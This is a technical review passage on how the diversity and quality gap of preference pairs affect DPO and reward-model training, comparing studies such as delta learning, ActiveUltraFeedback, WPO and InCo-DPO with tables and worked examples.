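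## Is it diversity that helps, or the quality of the responses?

A pool of models changes a preference dataset in several ways at once. Suppose one model answers the prompt about the late assignment four times, and a judge scores its answers 3, 3, 4 and 3 out of 5. Answers from four different models might score 1, 3, 4 and 5. If the developer trains on the best and worst answers, the pool adds variety, but it also raises the score of the chosen response from 4 to 5 and widens the gap within the pair from 1 to 4. When a pool produces a better policy, any of these changes could be responsible:

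- Variety: the responses cover more of the ways in which an answer can be good or bad.
- Better chosen responses: a pool is more likely to contain an excellent answer.
- A wider quality gap: a pool also contains poor answers, which make a clearer contrast with the good ones.

Earlier experiments don't separate diversity from quality well. The responses that Llama-3 wrote for Zephyr were better than UltraFeedback's, but probably also closer to each other in quality. Li and Khashabi raised the sampling temperature, which added variety but lowered quality.

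### What DPO learns from two sources

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue that the quality of the chosen responses matters most. Let $\pi_c$ be the distribution of the chosen responses and $\pi_r$ that of the rejected ones. With unlimited data and a fully flexible model, they prove that DPO reaches this policy:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_c(y \mid x)}{\pi_r(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

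If a pair contains responses A and B, the odds that A is the chosen one are $\pi_c(A)\,\pi_r(B)$ to $\pi_c(B)\,\pi_r(A)$. The DPO loss is lowest when the policy implies these odds for every pair, and the formula gives that policy. The proof assumes that the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt are independent. This is reasonable for pairs from two fixed models, but less so when a judge decides which response is chosen and which is rejected.

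Pan and colleagues conclude that the chosen responses limit what DPO can achieve. If $\beta = 1$ and the rejected responces come from the reference model, the optimal policy reduces to $\pi_c$, the distribution of chosen responses, so the policy learns to copy them. They think it unreasonable to expect a policy to write much better responses than the chosen ones.

But the same formula allows that in other cases. Suppose the reference model gives good answers 60% of the time, the chosen source 40% and the rejected source 20%. With $\beta = 1$, the formula gives a policy that writes good answers 80% of the time, whereas imitating the chosen source would lower the rate to 40%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the policy would almost always write good answers.

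The formula also doesn't make the chosen responses more important than the rejected ones. In this example with $\beta = 1$, raising the chosen source from 40% to 60% good answers would bring the policy to 90%, while lowering the rejected source from 20% to 5% would bring it to 95%. Experiments are needed to determine whether the chosen responses matter more in practice.

### Varying the two sides separately

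Pan and colleagues trained the Tülu 3 8B SFT model on prompts from UltraFeedback and from Open Assistant 2, a smaller public dataset. They collected five responses to each prompt and ranked them with a reward model as best, high, medium, low and worst. They then held one side of the pair fixed and varied the other. For UltraFeedback, the SFT model's LC win rate was 12.7% before DPO, and the results afterwards were:

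| Chosen | Rejected | Average reward of chosen | Average gap | LC win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Worst | −4.9 | 3.6 | 25.8% |
| Medium | Worst | −4.2 | 4.4 | 26.7% |
| High | Worst | −3.2 | 5.3 | 30.9% |
| Best | Worst | −0.9 | 7.6 | 36.5% |
| Best | Low | −0.9 | 4.0 | 34.5% |
| Best | Medium | −0.9 | 3.3 | 34.2% |
| Best | High | −0.9 | 2.3 | 33.6% |

In the first four rows, better chosen responses also widen the gap, so the two effects can't be separated using those rows alone. The first and fifth rows make a fairer comparison because their gaps are similar, and there the better chosen responses raised the win rate by 8.7 points. In the last four rows, which share the same chosen responses, more than tripling the gap added only 2.9 points.

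Another test kept the chosen responses the same and changed the rejected ones. Widening the average gap from 1.3 to 4.5 raised the LC win rate by 0.8 points, and widening it from 1.9 to 3.5 in a different dataset raised it by 1.4. This is good evidence that, beyond a certain point, making the rejected responses worse doesn't help much. However, none of these datasets had an average gap close to zero, so the experiments can't show how large a gap DPO needs.

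The quality of the chosen responses also had a much smaller effect outside AlpacaEval. Accuracy on GSM8K stayed between 78.6% and 80.8% across the seven rows of the table. Some of the gain in win rate may therefore come from the style of the best responses.

### When the policy writes the rejected responses

Pan and colleagues also consider pairing fixed chosen responses with rejected ones from the current policy. They prove that, for small $\beta$, DPO on these pairs behaves almost like supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses with a KL penalty added. When a policy samples its own responses, the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is zero because the probabilities must add up to one. So as long as every pair has a weight of about one half, the downward pushes on the rejected responses cancel on average, leaving only the upward push on the chosen ones.

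Their experiments support this. With the best UltraFeedback responses on the chosen side, this version of DPO reached an LC win rate of 37.6%, and supervised training on the same responses reached 35.8%. On Open Assistant 2, DPO reached 19.0% and supervised training reached 18.7%.

They then tested a small amount of on-policy data. For 10% or 20% of the prompts, the SFT model generated eight responses and the reward model selected the best. If this new response beat the original chosen one, it became the chosen response and the original became the rejected one. Otherwise, the new response became the rejected one. With high-quality stored data, replacing 10% of the pairs raised the LC win rate from 34.5% to 39.4%, and replacing 20% raised it to 39.2%. TruthfulQA fell by about 2 points.

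With lower-quality data, the reported gains were only 1.9 and 1.6 points, and even these may be too high. The baseline's scores are those of the low/worst dataset, but the average reward listed beside them is that of medium/worst, which the paper's appendix also describes as the basis of the mixture. Compared with medium/worst, the gains are 1.0 and 0.7 points. With either baseline, the policy's own responses helped much more when the stored chosen responses were good.

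### Learning from two weak models

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) found that preference pairs from weak models can improve a stronger one, so the quality of the chosen responses does not limit what DPO can teach. Their hypothesis is that a policy can learn from the difference in quality between two responses, or delta, even if imitating the better one would make the policy worse. This is the idea behind the pairs from a large and a small Qwen model in Olmo 3 and SmolLM3.

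Their simplest experiment counted bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 per response before training:

| Training | Headings per response |
|---|---|
| Imitate responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 3 | 6.1 |

Imitation moved the model towards using three headings. DPO trained it to favour more headings, and it turned almost every word into one. Learning from a difference can push a model beyond its examples, which is both a strength and a danger because the pairs set no limit on how far it goes.

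The effect also appeared with ordinary preference data. Geng and colleagues kept only the UltraFeedback responses from models weaker than the Llama 3 models they trained. Supervised training on the chosen responses lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average benchmark score from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the preference pairs instead raised it to 64.5.

In a larger test, they kept the prompts from the Tülu 3 preference dataset but discarded its responses and GPT-4o labels. A small model wrote every chosen response, and an even smaller one from the same family wrote every rejected response. The Tülu 3 8B SFT model averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks before DPO:

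| Source of the pairs | Average score of chosen model | Average score of rejected model | Tülu after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 45.8 | 63.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 38.7 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 34.3 | 59.3 |
| Original Tülu 3 dataset | – | – | 63.0 |

The best pair matched a dataset built with far stronger models and about $10,000 of GPT-4o labels. Some of the gain could come from learning mathematics from a better source, because the Qwen 3B model scored 63.1 on MATH and Tülu scored 31.2, even though the Qwen model's average was no higher than Tülu's. IFEval, which tests whether models follow precise instructions, is a cleaner example because the two Qwen models scored 64.0 and 44.2, both below Tülu's 71.3, and Tülu still rose to 78.6. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) confirms that pairs from weak models also work for reasoning models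 from two other families.

### How large a gap is enough?

Geng and colleagues made 21 datasets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models, and GPT-4o scored samples of the responses from 1 to 5. Results generally improved as the average score gap within a pair grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The quality of the chosen responses also mattered, but once it matched that of the model in training, further improvements added little.

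Tülu got worse in two cases, when the preferred responses came from the 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones came from either the 32-billion or the 14-billion model. During training on these pairs, Tülu became less likely to write either response. Geng and colleagues suspect that both responses were much better than Tülu's own, and that DPO was therefore teaching it to avoid good behavior.

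They also proved that a gap between weak teachers can help a stronger student in a simple classifier, where each model is a direction in space and its accuracy depends on the angle between that direction and the correct one. Let $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$ be the directions of the better and worse teachers, scaled to length 1. Training the student to prefer the better teacher's labels moves it, on average, along $\theta_c - \theta_r$. If the teachers are right 70% and 60% of the time, the cosines of their angles with the correct direction are 0.59 and 0.31. So $\theta_c - \theta_r$ has a component of 0.28 in the correct direction, even if the student is already right 80% of the time.

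The rest of $\theta_c - \theta_r$ comes from the teachers' errors. These errors do harm mainly when they align with the student's errors, and random directions in a high-dimensional space rarely align. At least 90% of random teacher pairs would improve the student, given these teacher and student accuracies and more than 2,000 dimensions.

Real models' errors aren't random, and two models from one family may differ in the same irrelevant way on every prompt, which suggests that variety could help. If the data came from $k$ pairs of teachers with equal gaps and independent errors, the useful part of the average update would stay the same, but the errors would shrink by a factor of about $\sqrt{k}$. This would help explain why Curci and colleagues got better results for most models when they replaced a fixed pair of models with nine in three tiers.

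### Thirty models and nine ways to pick a pair

The most extensive comparison is in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze et al., ICML 2026). Thirty models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, answered each UltraFeedback prompt, and the researchers compared nine ways of picking two of the answers. They trained the Tülu 3 8B SFT model on each resulting dataset with DPO, and separately trained a reward model from the same checkpoint.

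Their own main method is called double reverse Thompson sampling (DRTS). Thompson sampling is a way of making choices under uncertainty: draw a plausible value for each option and pick the option with the best draw. For the late-assignment prompt, with five answers instead of thirty, DRTS would work like this:

1. Twenty small neural networks, which share one frozen language model, each estimate the reward of every answer. Their average is the estimate, and their disagreement sets a range around it.
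2. DRTS draws a random value from each answer's range and picks the answer with the highest value.
3. It draws a fresh set of values and picks the answer with the lowest. If this is the same answer, it draws again.
4. A judge, Qwen3 235B, scores the two answers, and the one with the higher score becomes the chosen response.
5. After a batch of 64 prompts, the small networks train on the labels collected so far.

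The numbers might be:

| Answer | Estimated range | First draw | Second draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apology, explanation and new date | 1.7 to 2.3 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Apology and new date | 1.0 to 2.2 | **2.1** | 1.3 |
| Long, formal letter | 0.4 to 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| "I was busy" | −1.5 to −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.7 |
| Advice on a different problem | −1.8 to 0.0 | −0.3 | **−1.4** |

DRTS sends the second and fifth answers to the judge. The first answer has a higher estimate than the second, but the networks' estimate for the second is less certain, so the second sometimes gets the higher value in the random draw. DRTS therefore tends to find pairs with a wide gap without always picking the same two models.

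The next table shows all nine methods. The judge's scores run from 1 to 5. The DPO column gives the average gain on GSM8K, IFEval, TruthfulQA and AlpacaEval 2, and the last column gives the reward model's gain on RewardBench 2. Both gains are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Which two answers it picks | Chosen | Rejected | DPO gain | Reward model gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two | 4.52 | 3.56 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
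| UltraFeedback | Best of four random answers, and one of the rest | 4.75 | 3.81 | +0.036 | +0.287 |
| MaxMin | Best and worst of all 30 | 4.93 | 1.61 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| DeltaQwen | Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B, with no judge | 4.55 | 2.92 | +0.137 | +0.100 |
| InfoMax | The pair with the most uncertain outcome | 3.67 | 3.16 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| DTS | The highest in each of two draws | 4.86 | 4.58 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
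| MaxMinLCB | The safest winner and its toughest rival | 4.86 | 4.68 | +0.016 | +0.230 |
| DRTS | The highest in one draw, the lowest in another | 4.75 | 1.97 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | The pair that could have the widest gap | 4.71 | 2.11 | +0.120 | +0.339 |

For DPO, these results favor the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses as the explanation. The UltraFeedback method and DRTS had equally good chosen responses, but DRTS had much worse rejected ones and gained more than three times as much. DTS and MaxMinLCB had better chosen responses than DRTS but gained very little. DRTS also needed fewer labels, since 5,000 to 10,000 of its pairs gave better results than 60,000 random ones, but all thirty models still had to answer every prompt.

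This seems to contradict Pan and colleagues, who found that widening the gap hardly helped. It also doesn't fit Geng and colleagues' threshold, because random pairs already had a gap of nearly one point. The training method may explain part of the disagreement. Melikidze and colleagues repeated the comparison with SimPO, a relative of DPO that has no reference model and averages log-probabilities over the length of a response. The UltraFeedback method and DRTS then both gained 0.181, random pairs gained 0.166, and MaxMinLCB, with a gap of less than 0.2, gained only 0.007. With SimPO, some gap was necessary, but a very wide one added little, as in the earlier studies. The gap that DPO needs probably also depends on the judge's scale and the training settings, which differed between the papers.

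### Does a pool need variety, or weak responses to reject?

DeltaQwen gained the most from DPO with responses from only two models, which is evidence against the idea that DPO needs a varied pool. Its lead over DRTS comes from AlpacaEval. On the other three benchmarks the two were about equal, with average gains of 0.077 for DeltaQwen and 0.083 for DRTS. DeltaQwen's result is still hard to reconcile with Curci and colleagues' finding that fixed pairs of models do worse than a judged pool. Curci and colleagues trained different models and mostly used a smaller model for the chosen responses, but neither paper establishes why the results differ. The four benchmarks also don't test safety, where Wang and colleagues got their worst results from fixed pairings.

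Melikidze and colleagues tested the pool directly by running DRTS on parts of it:

| Pool | Average gain | Average gain without AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 models | +0.112 | +0.069 |
| 15 largest | +0.017 | +0.002 |
| 15 smallest | +0.073 | +0.062 |
| 5 largest and 5 smallest | +0.090 | +0.070 |

They conclude that diversity matters more than the size of the pool. The mixed pool of ten did far better than the 15 largest models, and with AlpacaEval excluded it matched the full pool. But the test changes the range of quality much more than the variety of sources. The 15 largest models, all with at least 27 billion parameters, come from eight developers, including DeepSeek, Google, Meta and Mistral, and the 15 smallest come from seven. If variety of sources were the main factor, these two pools should have performed about equally well.

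A shortage of weak responses explains the result better. DTS and MaxMinLCB could choose from all thirty models, but they kept picking two strong answers, and their gains of +0.023 and +0.016 are close to the +0.017 from the 15 largest models. Geng and colleagues' failed pairings of large Qwen models also fit this explanation. It is still an inference, because Melikidze and colleagues don't report the average gap for each smaller pool. But the test is much better evidence for including weak models than for including many different ones.

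A developer could test variety itself by changing the number of model families while keeping fixed both the quality of the chosen responses and the gap between chosen and rejected ones. The pool contains eight Qwen models, from 0.5 billion to 235 billion parameters, so the developer could run DRTS on those alone, then on eight models from different families with an equally wide range of sizes, and compare the results. None of these papers includes such a test.

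The variety that DPO can use may therefore be mostly in quality. Guo, Li and colleagues measure this for each prompt in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025). They sample several responses from one model and use a reward model to estimate the probability that each would beat each of the others. The variance of these probabilities is the prompt's preference variance. If all the responses earn the same reward, every probability is 0.5 and the variance is zero, however much the wording differs. If half of them score two points higher than the other half, the variance is about 0.07.

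A question such as "Are you an AI assistant?" tends to have a low variance, while a request for help with hacking can have a high one because the responses may range from a refusal to full instructions. When the responses are about equally good, the labels are nearly random and their effects on the model tend to cancel out. Guo and colleagues prove an upper limit on the DPO gradient that grows with the cube root of the variance plus an error term. This limit doesn't guarantee that a high-variance prompt will be useful, but their experiments suggest that many are. With UltraFeedback's original labels, which came from GPT-4 although the paper describes them as human, training on the 10% of prompts with the highest variance beat training on the whole dataset.

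### Why a reward model may need more variety

The nine methods affected reward models very differently from DPO. DeltaQwen, the fixed Qwen pair, was best for DPO but gave by far the worst reward model. InfoMax was among the worst methods for DPO but gave a better reward model than random pairs did. Even DTS, whose pairs had a gap of less than 0.3, produced a reward model that improved more than twice as much as DeltaQwen's. For reward models, drawing comparisons from many models seems to matter more than having wide gaps.

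A likely reason is that the two are used differently. A reward model has to score responses from any source, including pairs that differ only by a factual error. When trained on the fixed Qwen pair, it can instead learn to recognize which model wrote a response. In Pan and colleagues' formula, it learns $\log(\pi_c/\pi_r)$, or how much more likely the larger model was than the smaller one to write the text. That ratio is of little use for judging which of two answers from Llama and Gemma is correct.

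Reward models are prone to this kind of shortcut. *DynaCF* (2026) lists length, formatting, templates and expressions of confidence among the features that reward models can mistake for quality, and warns that a policy trained against the reward model can amplify the error. A wide gap in quality between chosen and rejected responses can make the problem worse. If every rejected response is obviously bad, the data may teach a preference for a certain format or for refusals, but not subtle differences in truthfulness (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

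DPO can make better use of the same crude signal because it starts from a model that already writes competent answers. Training that model to write less like a very small model and more like a large one may well improve its answers, even if its implied reward would be useless for judging other models' text. Tang and colleagues likewise found that ranking accuracy didn't predict how well a policy wrote.

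This explanation isn't certain, because DeltaQwen also had no judge, so the model that wrote a response completely determined its label. Adding a judge might repair some of the damage without any more models. When Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel one of their own datasets, in about a fifth of pairs it disagreed with the rule that the larger model wins. DPO gave similar average results with either set of labels, but nobody made the same comparison for a reward model.

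DRTS's advantage over random pairs for reward models is also doubtful. Its average gain over five repeated runs was +0.277 (standard deviation 0.025), almost the same as the +0.278 from the single run with random pairs. DRTS gave the better reward model on two of three other prompt sets, and random pairs did on the third. Its gain from DPO held up much better, averaging +0.114 over the five runs.

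A reward model with a higher benchmark score doesn't necessarily produce better labels for DPO. A Skywork reward model scored 0.839 on RewardBench 2, compared with 0.744 for the Qwen judge. But when Melikidze and colleagues used the Skywork model's scores to label pairs in early experiments, the resulting policies were significantly worse, so they kept the Qwen judge.

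## How can the mismatch be reduced without discarding the data?

Some methods for handling off-policy data leave the stored responses as unlikely under the policy as before. HyPO adds a KL penalty on the policy's own responses, and developers can filter the stored pairs, mix them with on-policy ones, or use them only in an early round of training. Other methods try to reduce the mismatch itself by reweighting the pairs, replacing part of their text, or training the policy until the text becomes more likely. These methods all risk losing some of the variety that made the data attractive.

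### Giving unfamiliar pairs less weight

DPO starts by giving every pair the same weight, even if the policy would almost never write either response. Weighted preference optimization (WPO), which Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) introduced in *WPO*, gives less weight to such pairs. Imagine sampling pairs from the current policy forever and keeping only those that happen to be in the dataset. Each stored pair would turn up in proportion to the product of its two probabilities. WPO imitates this process, without generating anything, by multiplying the loss for each pair by two weights:

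$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{WPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[w(x,y_c)\,w(x,y_r)\,\log\sigma(m)\big]$$

Here $m$ is the DPO margin, and training treats the weights as constants when it computes the gradient. In the imagined process, $w$ would simply be the probability of the response. But that is tiny for any long text and varies enormously between texts, so WPO uses an average per token:

$$w(x,y) = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{n}\frac{p_t}{q_t}\right)^{1/n}$$

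The response has $n$ tokens, and $p_t$ is the probability that the policy assigns to token $t$. The denominator $q_t$ is the average probability of a token that the policy samples at that point, which equals the sum of the squared probabilities of all tokens in the vocabulary. Dividing by $q_t$ corrects for the policy being more confident on some prompts than on others, so the policy's own responses get weights close to 1. *InCo-DPO* measured averages of 0.91 or more for on-policy responses and 0.60 or less for responses from another model.

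Take two pairs about the late assignment, and suppose the denominator is always 0.7:

| Pair | Typical token probability (chosen, rejected) | Weights | Weight of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short apology over a blunt excuse | 0.70, 0.63 | 1.0, 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Advice to visit the professor over a letter in legal language | 0.35, 0.42 | 0.5, 0.6 | 0.30 |

At the same margin, the unusual pair counts for a third as much as the familiar one. If such pairs made up 10% of the dataset, their share of the total weight would fall to under 4%. The responses that add the most diversity are often the ones the policy would rarely write, and these get the least weight. Without the averaging, the product of the full probabilities for 200-token responses would give the unusual pair about $10^{-95}$ times the weight of the familiar one, so it would have almost no effect.

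Zhou and colleagues tested WPO on UltraFeedback and on a mixed dataset, which combined samples from the policy with responses from GPT-4 Turbo. These are the LC win rates, averaged over five runs:

| Training | Mistral SFT model | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 26.0% |
| DPO on UltraFeedback | 20.6% | 28.2% |
| WPO on UltraFeedback | 24.4% | 33.8% |
| DPO on the mixed dataset | 37.9% | 44.2% |
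| WPO on the mixed dataset | 42.0% | 45.8% |

WPO beat DPO on both datasets, but changing the data helped much more than reweighting it. GPT-4 Turbo both labeled the mixed pairs and judged the test, so part of that larger gain may reflect a style it tends to rate highly. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that WPO doesn't fully close the gap with on-policy data. WPO also hurt performance on other tasks. After training on the mixed dataset, Llama-3 scored 66.7% on GSM8K with WPO and 75.1% with DPO, compared with 75.8% before training.

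They also tried using only one of the two weights. Weighting pairs by the rejected response alone worked about as well as full WPO, while weighting by the chosen response alone was usually worse than ordinary DPO. This fits the squeezing effect, in which the damage comes from lowering the probability of responses that are already unlikely. It also suggests that WPO could preserve more diversity by dropping the weight for the chosen response. In the example, the unusual pair would then count for 0.60 instead of 0.30, and the familiar one would stay at 0.90.

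Later comparisons are less favorable to WPO. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025), WPO improved on DPO in only three of six comparisons and did worse on both chat tests, though the paper calls the improvement consistent. The SFT model had written all of the pairs, so there was less mismatch to correct. In *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026) tested text-to-speech models that learned from real recordings. WPO did slightly worse than DPO with one model and much better with another.

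*InCo-DPO* reports the largest failure. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached an LC win rate of only 36.1% when trained with WPO on a mixture of its own responses and those of Qwen2.5-72B, compared with 48.1% for plain DPO on its own responses alone. With Gemma-2-9B-it, WPO did better than DPO in the same comparison, 72.3% to 68.4%. The researchers suspect that Llama-3 forgets earlier training under WPO. Unfamiliar text is unlikely to be the main cause, because WPO did almost as badly on more familiar data, with an average weight of 0.91. Zhou and colleagues got a much better result with WPO on the same model, so the method may be sensitive to training settings.

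### Why exact importance weights become unstable

Statistics has a standard correction for data from the wrong source, called importance weighting. It multiplies each example by its probability under the distribution of interest, divided by its probability under the source of the data. Ackermann and colleagues use it to retrain a reward model as the policy moves away from the SFT model that wrote the original pairs. For a source $\mu$, the weight of a pair is:

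$$w(x,y_c,y_r) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\mu(y_c \mid x)\,\mu(y_r \mid x)}$$

One way to reduce the mismatch is to weight each pair's loss by the probability that the current policy would write both responses, divided by the probability that the original policy would. The probability that a labeler prefers one response to the other doesn't depend on which policy wrote them, so it cancels out of this ratio. With unlimited data, the weighted loss equals the loss on pairs that the current policy would write, and the correction needs no new responses or labels.

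WPO keeps only the numerator of this fraction. Ackermann and colleagues show that this is exact only if the source was equally likely to write every possible response. The difference matters for diversity because WPO gives rare responses a low weight even when the policy and the source are equally likely to write them. A response with a one-in-a-million probability under both, for example, has an exact weight of 1, because the data already contain it as often as the policy would write it.

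The exact weight is a product over every token in both responses, so small differences multiply. Suppose each response has 200 tokens. If the policy gives every token in a pair a probability 5% higher than the source does, the weight is $1.05^{400}$, or about 300 million. If the probabilities are 5% lower, the weight is about one-billionth. A handful of pairs would then dominate the reward model's training. Ackermann and colleagues' bound on the error grows in proportion to the largest possible weight.

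One remedy is to cap the ratio by dividing by a mixture of the two distributions instead of by the source alone. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) does this for general classification problems, because the plain ratio can diverge wherever the training data have low probability. Ackermann and colleagues also divide by a mixture, and they raise the weights to the power 0.001, which reduces even a weight of 300 million to about 1.02.

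The full method still raised PPO's win rate from 62.9% to 73.6% on summarization with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, but weights this close to equal probably contributed little to the gain. The method also measures the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original SFT model. In a separate set of single runs, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%. Retraining the reward model once brought it to 68.6%, and retraining it twice brought it to 71.7%.

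Exact weights also require the probability that the source model assigned to each response. Developers can compute this if they generated the pairs from a known SFT model, but not if the responses came from the proprietary models in UltraFeedback's pool.

### Letting the policy finish another model's answer

*InCo-DPO* changes the responses themselves. It first compared two sets of responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, five from the policy and five from Qwen2.5-72B, a much larger model. A reward model picked the best and worst of each set for DPO. Qwen's responses helped the lightly trained Mistral-Base more than its own did, but this was not true for Llama-3-8B-Instruct or Gemma-2-9B-it. For Llama-3, the difference in LC win rate was small (46.9% with Qwen's responses against 48.1% with its own).

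Responses from a single outside source therefore helped a lightly trained model here, whereas in Sun and colleagues' experiment, Llama-3's responses helped Zephyr, a model closely related to this one, no more than Zephyr's own did. Qwen2.5-72B writes far better than Llama-3-8B, and choosing from five responses instead of two widens the gap in quality. Either difference could explain the result.

To get some of Qwen's quality without so much unfamiliar text, the researchers built pairs in which two models share the writing:

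1. The stronger model writes the first 2, 4 or 8 tokens of an answer.
2. The policy continues from there to the end, at a slightly lower temperature than usual so that it stays close to its typical wording.
3. A reward model scores five such answers to each prompt and picks the best and worst.

The first few words of a response can change the whole answer. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks for a description of a specific event. The policy refuses when it answers on its own, but tells a detailed story when given the opening "A few years ago".

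The table gives the results for Gemma-2-9B-it. The last column is the win rate on Arena-Hard, a test with 500 difficult prompts.

| Source of the responses | Average reward | Average WPO weight | LC win rate | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma itself | 0.147 | 0.91 | 68.4% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.151 | 0.54 | 65.8% | 54.6% |
| Qwen's opening, Gemma's continuation | 0.150 | 0.90 | 71.9% | 60.8% |
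| Qwen's answer, rewritten by Gemma | 0.151 | 0.68 | 68.4% | 56.9% |

Shared answers earned almost as much reward as Qwen's and were almost as familiar as Gemma's. They also raised Llama-3's LC win rate from 48.1% to 50.6%. The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because the researchers tuned its learning rate and opening length but took the settings for on-policy DPO from earlier work. On HelpSteer2's prompts, though, the gain was 7.3 points, which seems too large to come from tuning alone.

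The average weight understates how unlikely the policy is to produce these answers. Suppose the policy gives each token of its own answers a probability of 0.7. In a 200-token answer from another model, it gives the first four tokens only 0.05 each and the rest 0.7. The geometric mean probability per token falls only from 0.70 to 0.66, but the policy is about 38,000 times less likely to produce that opening than one of its own. The method can therefore train the policy on answers that it would almost never start, even if it could continue them easily.

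The method keeps little from the outside model beyond the opening. Any idea that appears later in Qwen's answer is lost unless the opening leads to it, and the lower temperature makes the continuations more alike. Longer openings didn't solve this, as the best results came with 2 to 10 tokens and the average reward fell beyond about 50. The researchers tested three outside models one at a time. Combining openings from several might add more variety.

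Rewriting keeps more of the outside content, but under ordinary DPO it was no better than using Gemma's own responses. With WPO, it reached an LC win rate of 75.7%, the highest for Gemma in the paper. Its Arena-Hard score was 61.0%, however, below the 63.7% for shared answers with WPO. At least for Gemma, reweighting seems most useful when the responses are good but still differ somewhat from what the model would generate.

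Vu and colleagues adapted the idea to speech. They first trained models on targets in which an expert supplied the opening 40% to 80% of the tokens, and then on complete expert recordings. Training GPT-SoVITS with DPO directly on real recordings raised its word error rate, the share of words that a speech recognizer gets wrong, from 9.5% to 18.1%, while the staged approach left it at 9.5%. For another model, CosyVoice, which trained on synthetic expert speech, direct training lowered the error rate from 3.9% to 3.3%, but the staged approach raised it to 4.3%. This isn't a close test of the original method, because the expert openings were much longer than those in *InCo-DPO* and most of the harm to CosyVoice came in the second stage. The GPT-SoVITS result does show that more familiar targets can prevent damage without improving the model.

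### Training on the chosen responses first

A developer can also leave the data unchanged and adapt the model to it with supervised training on the chosen responses. This makes those responses more probable, and the resulting checkpoint serves as both the starting policy and the reference model for DPO. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that this can be advisable when the responses come from another model, but treats the choice as a setting to tune because the best option varies.

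Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, tested this on Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Instruct, a model that answers questions about images. The preference pairs came from MMPR, a dataset that other researchers had collected for a different family of models. They compared three approaches:

| Training | What happened |
|---|---|
| DPO alone | The loss fell slowly and training was unstable |
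| DPO with a supervised loss added | The loss fell quickly, slowed down, then fell quickly again |
| Supervised training on the chosen responses, then DPO | Training was the most stable, with the lowest loss and the highest accuracy at ranking pairs |

Yu and colleagues think the middle approach slowed down because the model had to learn the format of the new responses before it could learn from the preferences. With supervised training first, the model has already learned the format when preference training starts.

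They report only training loss and ranking accuracy for this test, and neither measures how well the model answers questions. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, offline policies ranked pairs better than online ones but wrote worse responses. Having just trained on the chosen responses may also make it easier for the model to distinguish them from the rejected ones, which could lower the loss without improving the model's answers.

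This approach is risky when the stored responses are worse than the policy's own, though less so for a lightly trained model. In Geng and colleagues' experiment, imitating the chosen responses of weaker models lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average score by nearly 8 points, while DPO on the same preference pairs raised it slightly.

In principle, this method keeps more diversity than WPO, because every chosen response gets full weight and supervised training raises the probability of all of them. But Ren and Sutherland found that longer supervised training makes the later squeezing effect worse. The rejected responses also remain less probable under the model unless the developer trains on them too.

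Another experiment by Yu and colleagues shows that removing the mismatch isn't enough by itself. They had the model write its own answers and built preference pairs from them in two ways. When they labeled answers only by the final outcome, DPO lowered the average score on three benchmarks from 81.1 to 75.8. When a judge scored each answer against a checklist written for that question, DPO raised it to 82.7.

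### How stale can a model's own samples be?

A developer who can generate new responses has to decide how often to refresh them. Strictly on-policy training alternates between generating responses and learning from them, so some hardware sits idle at each stage. In asynchronous training, a copy of the policy generates the next batch while the policy learns from the current one, so every response is at least slightly out of date by the time the policy learns from it. Lambert lists stability and keeping a useful learning signal as the main difficulties.

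Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous RLHF*, measured how much staleness different algorithms can tolerate. On the Reddit summarization task, they had a 410-million-parameter model generate $N$ batches of responses at a time, then updated it once on each batch. The data are all on-policy when $N = 1$, but when $N = 64$ the last update in each round uses responses generated 63 updates earlier.

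| Algorithm | Effect of stale responses |
|---|---|
| PPO | Best at $N = 1$ and similar at $N = 2$, then much worse |
| RLOO, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm | Much worse as $N$ grows |
| Imitating the better of two samples | Also loses much of its performance |
| Online DPO | Most robust, and the only one that still learned reasonably well at $N = 64$ |

Imitation also used two samples per prompt, so the number of samples can't explain DPO's advantage. Noukhovitch and colleagues suggest that the advantage may come from DPO's comparison between a chosen and a rejected response. Larger policies also tolerated mismatch better. A policy with 2.8 billion parameters came close to the best result even at $N = 64$, whereas using a larger reward model didn't have this effect.

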